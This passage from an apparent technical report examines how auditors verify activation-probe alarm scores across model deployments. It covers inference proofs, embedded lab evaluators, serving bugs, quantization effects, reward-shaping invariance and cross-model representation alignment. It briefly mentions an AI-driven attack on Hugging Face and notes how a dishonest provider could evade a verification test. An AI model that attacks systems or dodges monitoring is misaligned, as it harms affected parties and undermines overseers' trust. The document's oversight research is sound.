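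*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation in randomly chosen layers and has been applied to a model with 70 billion parameters, but that result comes from a single run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving training on 512 tokens takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, so proving a whole training run remains far off.

These inference systems prove which tokens a model produced, but the disputed account depends on a probe score. Adding the probe should be easy, since w·h + b needs only 4,096 multiplications, but someone still has to build and test it.

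### What recomputation exposes

Without such a proof, the auditor needs the weights and the full prompt, including the provider's hidden instructions. *FlashProve-Next* points out that customers of a closed model lack both, as well as the sampling seed, so they can't use fingerprints or replay on their own. The weights are the provider's most valuable secret, and the prompts may contain customers' medical, legal or business secrets.

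The conflict over prompts is milder in an individual dispute, because the suspended user can agree to let the auditor read the prompt in question. The auditor can write the 2,000 prompts for measuring the noise band or take them from public sources, so they don't have to come from other customers.

Logged hidden states can expose what a user wrote, because they depend on the text that produced them. Anyone with the weights could test a guess about that text by computing its hidden states and comparing them with the log, just as an auditor does to confirm a logged hidden state. Logging only a short fingerprint of the hidden states doesn't remove the risk. Activation-DiFR's fingerprints are sensitive enough to reveal that a model ran with 4-bit weights, and a different text should change the hidden states far more. The provider should therefore give hidden states and fingerprints the same access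 rules and deletion dates as the conversations themselves.

Even a refusal to produce a proof can leak information about the hidden activations. If a server's floating-point result strays too far from the integer version, an honest provider can't prove it, and whether this happens depends on those activations. *FlashProve-Next* argues that any such refusal rate above zero would let someone with enough queries learn about them.

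### Where the auditor can work

The most practical arrangement today is to replay the computation on the provider's premises. The weights stay where they are, and the auditor uses the same GPUs and software, so the tolerance can stay narrow. Because the provider also controls the machines, the auditor should bring the program that computes the hashes, compare the weights with a commitment that the provider published before the dispute, and choose the test prompts without telling the provider in advance.

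Scher and Thiergart suggest a jointly trusted data center as the alternative for rival governments. They propose running evaluations in trusted execution environments, which run only code that both sides have approved and keep each side's secrets from the other. They expect most of the mechanisms they reviewed to need years of development, but think inspections, interviews and whistleblower protections could partly substitute for them in the meantime.

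Disclosing samples takes much less computing time than a full proof. The provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals only those the auditor picks, as ReplayAudit does with training steps. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a complete run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, and the client checked a sample in 12.4 milliseconds. A full zkLLM proof for the same model took 388 seconds. However, each sample contains the weights and activations along one path through the network, so frequent checks would gradually reveal the model. A random sample also doesn't help the suspended user unless it includes that request.

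Of these arrangements, only a private proof would let the user check the result without an auditor, but it cannot yet replace access for a closed model behind a commercial service.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly used the same kind of interface as customers. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the model and its raw chain of thought, but it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is too late. The behavior behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development.

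In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. UA.News's *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays the terms from a TechCrunch report. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of the model's architecture. METR may say what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

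METR was the only evaluator at this level when the report appeared. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture for an evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

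OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the program falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Evaluators who rely on staff to explain which logs exist would learn less if those staff were afraid to talk.

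Anthropic and OpenAI arranged this access to assess risks from their models, not to settle customer complaints. But an embedded evaluator could recompute the suspended user's score on the provider's hardware if the contract allowed it to run the weights on a logged prompt. Under terms like METR's, the evaluator might have to leave the prompt and the architecture out of the published report, but it could still publish its conclusion about the alarm.

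## Comparing deployments that run the same weights

An evaluator who wants to recompute a score on the provider's hardware first needs to know which hardware to use. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. If a model's weights are public, dozens of other companies may serve it too. A prompt that sets off the alarm with a score of 0.902 on one of these deployments might score too low to set it off on another.

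### What differs between instances

Rounding differs between chips and kernels, but quantization makes larger differences because it changes the weights. The simplest method replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step s:

ŵ = s · round(w / s), where s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here b is the number of bits, and the maximum is over a group of weights. If the largest weight in the group is 0.7, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.138 with 8 bits and 0.1 with 4.

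Storing the KV cache at lower precision changes the keys and values that later tokens attend to, but not the weights. The sampling code runs after the model computes the logits, so it affects hidden states only through the tokens it picks. The serving software also turns a conversation into tokens, and if two instances do this differently, their hidden states differ from the first mismatched token onward.

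### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's aim is that users get the same quality of response from every platform. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults prevented this.

| Fault | Began | Where | Models | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Mostly Anthropic's own service | Sonnet 4 | September 4 to 18 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | TPU servers of Anthropic's own service | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
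| Faulty selection of likely tokens | August 25 or 26 | TPU servers of Anthropic's own service | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From September 4 |

The first fault sent some requests to servers configured for conversations of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on August 29 made it much worse, and 16% were misrouted in the worst hour, on August 31. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Anthropic doesn't explain how those servers' settings differed, so outsiders can't tell whether the hidden states changed. A log that recorded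 only the model's name would not have revealed the error.

The second fault came from a performance optimization that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The third fault took longest to develop:

1. The sampler considers only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of, for example, 0.99. It has to sort the tokens to find them, and since the model is spread over many chips, this sorting involves several chips too.
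2. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32 because the TPU handles that format natively. Operations that should have agreed on the most likely token sometimes disagreed, and that token dropped out of consideration.
3. Engineers noticed the missing token at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added a workaround.
4. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.
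5. The workaround had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the sampler used an approximate top-k operation, which quickly finds the k most likely tokens and may make mistakes among the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results.

The mismatch in step 2 can remove the most probable token. Suppose one operation computes the highest probability as 0.4025 in FP32, and another keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high. BF16 numbers in this range are about 0.002 apart, so the top token's probability rounds to 0.4023 and the second operation removes it.

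The top-k bug was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation and moved some more operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

The top-k bug acted after the model had computed its logits. The hidden states for any given text would have been normal, so an auditor who compared only fingerprints would have found nothing wrong. Checking the chosen tokens against the logits could have exposed the bug. Karvonen and colleagues blame the stray Thai characters on the missing top tokens, but Anthropic describes the two problems as separate faults.

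Anthropic's tests missed the problems. The company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tries changes on a small group of servers first. But Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so occasional wrong tokens didn't noticeably lower the scores. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change.

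Anthropic's privacy rules made the investigation harder because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The engineers often couldn't see the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. The company has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. If a provider writes its own test prompts, engineers can read every internal value the prompts produce without reading users' conversations.

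### Companies serving Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that the model performs inconsistently across the companies that serve it. Moonshot's test replays conversations in which the model may call a tool and compares each vendor's responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

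An early version sent 4,000 requests to each vendor. It counted the different ways replies ended and the numbers of valid and invalid tool calls, then converted the distance between each vendor's counts and the official ones into a similarity score. According to SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a secondhand summary of the project, Moonshot's faster "Turbo" service scored 99.3%, NovitaAI 92.9%, Groq 89.4%, Fireworks 88.8%, Nebius 70.5%, Chutes 49.1% and AtlasCloud 48.9%.

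Matching totals can hide differences, because a vendor could make the right number of tool calls in the wrong conversations. The later version described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* therefore compares the decision to call a tool prompt by prompt. It combines precision (the share of the vendor's calls that the official service also made) and recall (the share of the official calls that the vendor made) into an F1 score:

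F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 0.73 is the rough pass mark. The test also checks whether each call's arguments have the required format.

A low score doesn't reveal its cause, and the cause may have nothing to do with arithmetic. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's results using vLLM. Moonshot's service made 1,286 valid tool calls in the test, while vLLM made only 218. The engineer found three faults:

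- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to start its reply, so the model often just continued the conversation as plain text.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted the empty text to a list, and the code for that list ended up in the prompt.
- vLLM's parser threw away valid calls if the model had written their identifiers in a slightly different form.

The first two faults changed the model's input, so even a perfect copy of Moonshot's hardware would have computed different hidden states. The third discarded part of the output after the model had computed it correctly.

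With these problems mostly fixed, vLLM's F1 score was 0.836, above EvalScope's pass mark for a later version of the model. However, 318 of its 1,325 calls were still invalid, including some to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents calls to such tools with extra software that restricts which tokens the model can generate, so a vendor's deployment can behave differently even with the right weights.

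Sampler settings are another common cause. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, incorrect settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. The newer verifier it introduces first checks that the vendor enforces the correct settings, then tests image input, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers. Moonshot includes the long answers because they expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

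### Five providers of Llama 3.1 8B

Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to test five commercial services in November 2025. They sent each service 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 and collected up to 500 tokens per reply, for a total of about half a million tokens per service. They then scored the replies against their own BF16 copy of the model. To interpret the scores, they also tested four instances of their own: one in BF16, one with 8-bit weights, one with an 8-bit KV cache and one with 4-bit weights.

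Groq's score fell between those of the BF16 instance and the one with an 8-bit cache, which fits the near-BF16 service it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised 8-bit weights, and its score was close to that of the instance using them. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. From the replies, Karvonen and colleagues found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. They don't claim that any of the five served a degraded model.

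To tell whether services differ in their templates or in their arithmetic, an auditor would need the token IDs each service fed to its model. A dishonest provider could also pass this test by running the full model only at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for all other requests.

### Tests that see only the outputs

The Llama test needs a copy of the weights, which the public doesn't have for a closed model. Model equality testing needs only a set of trusted replies to compare with the service's replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a question of whether two samples come from the same distribution. One of its tests uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

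MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

x and x′ are trusted replies, y and y′ are replies from the service, E is an average over pairs, and k counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character.

Suppose every reply is one letter. The trusted model answers A half the time and B half the time, while the service answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Two trusted replies match with probability 0.5, two service replies with probability 0.68, and one of each with probability 0.5. MMD² is therefore 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the distributions were the same, but real samples rarely give exactly zero, so the auditor tests whether the result is larger than chance would produce.

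For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test (2025) compares one reply from the service with typically 100 from a local reference copy of the model. It scores each reply by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens, then finds the position of the service's reply among the others. If the service runs the same model, every position should be equally likely. If the service's replies are repeatedly near one end across prompts, that suggests a different model. Karvonen and colleagues note that the test doesn't reliably distinguish a model with 8-bit weights from the original.

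*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the replies labeled GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed significantly from the official models' replies on two sets of test questions. The paper cautions that passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled questions. The significance level is 5%, so a faithful service would still fail about one test in twenty.

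None of these tests can show that internal values match. For example, one provider's software could store the entries of every hidden state in a different order and rearrange the weights accordingly. The outputs would stay the same apart from rounding, but if a hidden state changed from (3, 1) to (1, 3), a probe with w = (1, 0) would give 1 instead of 3. A failed test is just as hard to interpret, because the cause could be a different model, lower-precision weights, a different system prompt or a different temperature.

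### Whether probe scores survive quantization

Probes can usually still separate prompts that have a property from prompts that don't after the model is quantized. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then used them unchanged on quantized copies. The probes looked for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among similar safe ones. Duan measured how well each probe separated the prompts using the AUC.

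Across five quantization methods, including 8-bit and 4-bit formats, the median AUC fell by only 0.002 to 0.006. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 16 of 840 combinations of model, probe, layer, training sample and method, and it never fell below 0.70. Three of the five methods ran on only one model, Qwen.

More detailed internal values are less stable. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. Duan kept the autoencoder fixed and reduced the precision of the model's weights. A feature counted as surviving if its values before and after quantization had a correlation above 0.9. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

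| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

With 7 bits, the model predicted text better than the original, even though nearly a fifth of its features no longer matched the original's. An auditor who checked only perplexity would have missed this mismatch. Features that reached high values in the original model were the most likely to still match.

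The two studies are compatible. The feature study used the simplest form of rounding, while the probe study included methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, which are designed to limit the damage from rounding. A probe for a broad property may also draw on many features, so it can keep working when some of them become less accurate.

Other research is consistent with most of the information remaining after quantization. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) found that quantized models keep internal representations of whether a statement is true, even when a deceptive prompt leads them to say something false. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that the number of neurons that never activate stayed about the same with 4-bit and 8-bit weights.

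However, an alarm depends on a fixed threshold, which AUC doesn't test. If quantization lowered every score by 0.010, the AUC would stay the same because the order of the scores wouldn't change, but an attack that used to score 0.905 would no longer trigger an alarm set at 0.900. A correlation would miss this shift too. Duan also reports recall at fixed false-alarm rates, but the threshold for that measure normally moves with the scores.

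Khatri provides the most direct evidence on fixed verdicts, finding that changes in batch size and numerical precision rarely flipped one. There is very little published evidence on what happens to a fixed threshold when a provider quantizes a model, moves it to another kind of chip or changes its serving software, so providers will have to measure the effects on their own probes.

### How to compare two instances

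A provider or auditor can compare instances A and B as follows:

1. Record both configurations and check the hashes of the weights and the probe. If B uses a quantized copy, its hash will differ, and the provider should show how it made the copy from the original weights.
2. Choose test prompts that contain no customer data, with a range of lengths and many scores near the threshold. Give both instances the same token IDs. Then send the same conversations as ordinary messages and check that both instances convert them to the same tokens, which would have caught two of the Kimi faults.
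3. Run every prompt several times on each instance with different batch sizes, and subtract the scores prompt by prompt: d = s_B − s_A. Also subtract scores from repeated runs on the same instance to measure the noise.
4. Report the average and spread of d alongside that noise. Do the same for the distance between hidden states.
5. Use prompts with known labels to measure false alarms and missed attacks on each instance separately.

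Pairing the scores makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, but d has a standard deviation of only 0.0023. If A and B each scored a different set of 1,000 prompts, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 0.009, which is too large to detect a shift of 0.010 reliably. If both scored the same 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 0.00007.

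The next two tables show what a report might contain, with invented numbers.

| Comparison | Average difference | Range of the middle 99% |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | 0 | −0.006 to 0.006 |
| B with B | 0 | −0.006 to 0.006 |
| B minus A | −0.010 | −0.016 to −0.004 |

| Instance | Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 1,000) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 900 | 100 |
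| B | 0.900 | 870 | 80 |
| B | 0.890 | 900 | 100 |

Both instances are equally consistent, but B's scores are lower. The suspended user's prompt, which scored 0.902 on A, would typically score about 0.892 on B and not raise an alarm. With one threshold for both, the user's suspension would have depended on which instance the load balancer sent the prompt to. Lowering B's threshold to 0.890 corrects this, though the provider should confirm the new threshold on prompts it didn't use to choose it. If d varied widely from prompt to prompt, no single adjustment would make the two instances agree.

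The comparison also has to reach the servers that customers use. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, 100 randomly routed test requests would have had a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and 500 would have had a 98% chance. Each request would have needed a new session, because follow-up messages tended to stay on the same server. Only about four of the 500 would have reached a wrong server, too few to change an average noticeably, so the provider should compare each test request with a reference run of the same request.

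## Comparing models with different weights

Providers eventually replace their models, which changes the weights as well as the hardware and software. Even if the new model gave the same answers as the old one, it could compute them from different internal values. A probe and an alarm threshold chosen for the old model might then be useless on the new one.

### Equal outputs from different hidden values

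This example uses two tiny networks, each with one input x and one hidden unit. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Network A: y = 3 · ReLU(2x)

Network B: y = 1 · ReLU(6x)

Networks A and B both return 6x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. But for positive x, the hidden value is 2x in A and 6x in B. An alarm that goes off when the hidden value exceeds 5 will fire above x = 2.5 in A and above about x = 0.83 in B. At x = 1, only B sets off the alarm, although both networks correctly return 6. The prediction error depends only on the output, so minimizing it doesn't favor either hidden scale.

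There are more ways to change a larger network's weights without changing its output. Besides reordering the hidden units, one can rotate the whole hidden state if no ReLU or similar function acts on its individual entries and the next layer's weights undo the rotation. A quarter turn, for example, changes a hidden state of (3, 1) to (−1, 3).

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove how far this freedom extends at the last layer. Suppose two models have hidden states of the same length and give the same logits for every input. Suppose also that neither has redundant dimensions, meaning that the hidden states vary in every direction and every direction affects the logits. Then an invertible matrix G and a vector b exist such that

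h_B = G·h_A + b

This is an affine map, which can rotate, stretch, skew and shift. The new model still contains everything a linear probe could read in the old one. To get the same scores from h_B, an auditor has to replace the probe's weights w with (G⁻¹)ᵀw and use a new constant, because the old w corresponds to a different direction in the new model.

The theorem covers only the final layer, and a real replacement never gives exactly the same logits. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which nearly equal outputs imply a nearly linear relationship between the hidden states. How close the relationship is to linear depends on the output weights, because the models' hidden states can differ a lot along a direction that has little effect on the logits.

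### Order, differences and ratios

Temperature scales have a milder form of this problem. A day at 20 °C isn't twice as warm as one at 10 °C, because the zero is arbitrary and the ratio changes in Fahrenheit. But a rise of 10 degrees is twice a rise of 5 on either scale. Similarly, the meaningful comparisons between two models' internal values depend on how their scores are related.

| Model B's score | A's scores of 1, 2 and 4 become | What survives |
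|---|---|---|
| The same | 1, 2, 4 | Everything, including thresholds |
| Shifted: s + 3 | 4, 5, 7 | Order and differences |
| Rescaled: 3s | 3, 6, 12 | Order and ratios |
| Rescaled and shifted: 3s + 3 | 6, 9, 15 | Order and the ratios between differences |
| Bent: s² | 1, 4, 16 | Order only |
| Read from a different unit or a rotated direction | Possibly unrelated numbers | Nothing guaranteed |

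The two ReLU networks belong in the "rescaled" row. An auditor who knew the factor of 3 could raise B's threshold from 5 to 15, so that both alarms fire above x = 2.5. After a rotation, individual entries are no longer comparable, but the distances and angles between hidden states stay the same.

A probe's AUC is the same in the first five rows of the table, but an old threshold works only in the first.

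### Rewards and value estimates

Theorists have worked out exactly which changes to a reward are harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). So does potential shaping, which adds a term that depends on the state s before an action and the state s′ after it:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and Φ can be any function of the state that is zero once the task has ended. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this preserves the best policies in every environment, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022).

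Suppose an agent goes from the start to either L or R and then finishes. Let γ be 0.5, and let Φ be 2 at the start, 8 at L and 0 at R.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to L | 0 | 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2 | 2 |
| L to end | 8 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 0 |
| Start to R | 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| R to end | 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 |

With the original rewards, going through L is worth 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 and going through R is worth 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. With the new rewards, the two routes are worth 2 and 1, so L is still the better choice by 1. But the value of being at L has fallen from 8 to 0 while the value of being at R is still 2, so R is now the state with the higher value. An auditor who compared the value estimates of two agents, one trained on each set of rewards, would think they disagreed about L, even though they act identically.

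*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the general rule that shaping lowers the value of every policy from state s by Φ(s). Subtracting two values for the same state cancels Φ(s). An auditor should therefore compare how much better one action is than another in the same state, rather than how good the states are. If one reward may also be a rescaled version of the other, only the ratios between these differences are meaningful.

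Another harmless change divides an action's reward differently among its possible outcomes. If an action leads to two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 4 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 2. The change is harmless only while the probabilities stay the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward equivalent to the true one in the training environment can give arbitrary average values to every action whose outcome probabilities are different in a new environment.

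Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, turn these results into a distance between rewards. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by shaping, positive rescaling and this kind of redistribution. Simply subtracting the rewards can mislead, because R and 100R are far apart but rank policies identically, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close together and rank them in opposite orders. STARC first puts each reward into a standard form. One way is to choose a policy, compute its value V in every state, and replace each reward with the average over outcomes of

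R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

Dividing the result by its overall size removes the scale, so the two rewards can then be compared using an ordinary distance. In the example, using the policy that goes through L turns both the original and the shaped rewards into 0, 0, −1 and 0. The method needs the environment's transition probabilities, which are hard to write down for something as open-ended as a conversation.

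Reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, have an arbitrary zero for a simpler reason. Developers usually train them on people's choices between two replies to the same prompt, and assume that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Reward scores of 3 and 1 give a 0.88 probability that the first reply is preferred, and so do scores of 103 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. Similarly, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), if people compare code only with other code, nothing in the data supports comparing scores for code with scores for other kinds of text. A reply that scores 3 under one reward model isn't necessarily worse than a reply that scores 5 under another, or even under the same one if the prompts differ.

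### Four ways to align hidden states

Researchers have developed several ways to compare hidden states from models with different weights. All of them start by running the same inputs through both models.

**Similarity indices** reduce the comparison to one number. Put model A's hidden states in the rows of a matrix X and model B's in the rows of Y, and subtract the average of each column. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

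CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA assumes that rotation and overall scale don't matter. It equals 1 for the two ReLU networks, so it can't warn an auditor that the threshold has moved. It can also be high by accident. If hidden states have far more entries than there are inputs, purely random ones are all about equally far apart, which makes any two sets of them look alike.

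**Learned maps** convert one model's hidden states into the other's. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fits a matrix M and a vector b by minimizing the average distance between the two sides of

h_B ≈ M·h_A + b

This assumes that the layers contain the same information in linearly related forms. The two models' hidden states can have different lengths. To move a probe from A to B, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fit the map in the other direction, h_A ≈ N·h_B + c. Then

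w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

so the transferred probe is Nᵀw. The constant w·c doesn't affect the AUC, but leaving it out would shift every score relative to the threshold. Without a map, even the units can be incompatible. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance of an entry, among texts with the same label, was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. The typical spread was therefore more than 600 times as large in Gemma.

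The main weakness of a learned map is that it can have far more parameters than the data can determine. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted maps with up to 4.2 million parameters (2,048 × 2,048) from 128 examples. A map can also match most of the hidden state but miss the part that matters. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) suggests this may be why its probes lost accuracy on another model's hidden states, even though the mapped states looked very similar to the real ones.

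**Relative coordinates** need no fitted map. The auditor chooses a few anchor inputs a₁ to a_k and describes every other input by its similarity to them:

r_i(x) = cos(h(x), h(a_i))

For h = (3, 1) and anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the coordinates are 0.95 and 0.32, and rotating all three vectors leaves them unchanged. Stretching all three vectors tenfold along the first axis changes the coordinates to 0.999 and 0.03. The method therefore depends on the models differing by little more than rotation and scale, but under Lee and Kondor's theorem, models with identical outputs can differ by any invertible stretch. The results also depend on which anchors are chosen.

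**Jointly trained dictionaries**, or crosscoders, extend sparse autoencoders to two models. One list of features z has to reconstruct the hidden states of both:

z = σ(E_A·h_A + E_B·h_B + c)

ĥ_A = D_A·z + d_A and ĥ_B = D_B·z + d_B

σ sets most features to zero. If a feature contributes substantially to both reconstructions, the models share it. If it contributes only to B's, it may be new in B. Minder and colleagues used this method in 2025 to look for concepts that chat training had added to a base model. It assumes that a sparse list of common features can describe both models. Its weakness is that another training run may produce a different list, as happens with autoencoders for a single model.

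### Do models converge?

Some researchers expect different models to become easier to align with one another as they improve. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, whatever their architecture or type of data. Studies comparing text and image models supported this, finding greater similarity between more capable models.

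*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* gives some evidence that models of one generation are already alike. It fitted a linear map from each of five models, including the non-transformer Mamba, to each of the others. For inputs not used in the fitting, the mapped hidden state was closer to its true counterpart than to any of 31 others in 70% to 97% of cases, depending on the pair. Guessing would have succeeded 3% of the time.

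In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) reply that much of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it, since making a model wider or deeper can by itself raise a similarity score. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the inputs so that they no longer matched between models, recalculated the score each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this correction largely removed the trend toward greater similarity in larger models for CKA and two other global measures.

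Models still tend to place the same inputs close together, even when one model processes images and the other text, but the distances between those inputs differ from model to model. The mapping result is compatible with this, since finding the right counterpart among 32 inputs is itself a test of which inputs are neighbors. Shared neighbors give an auditor a good reason to try moving a probe to a new model, but no reason to expect the same threshold to work, because a threshold depends on distances.

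### Whether features recur across random seeds

Logging the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations doesn't fully avoid arbitrary coordinates, because autoencoders trained on the same model don't all find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared.

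In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

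The average obscures two groups of features. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The share of features in each group depends on how the autoencoder forces most features to zero. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the largest ones.

| Type | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
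|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

In this table, the types with more stable features reconstruct the hidden states less accurately. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK's features were still unstable with ten times as much data as in the main experiment.

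Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the hidden space, so they weren't random. Different runs seem to describe that region using different sets of directions, just as any two directions that aren't parallel can serve as axes for a plane.

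A plausible description doesn't show that a feature will recur. When the team repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. An auditor who logs "feature 4,017" should also log a hash of the autoencoder, because the number doesn't identify the same feature in another autoencoder. A feature found in several independently trained autoencoders is less likely to be an accident of one run.

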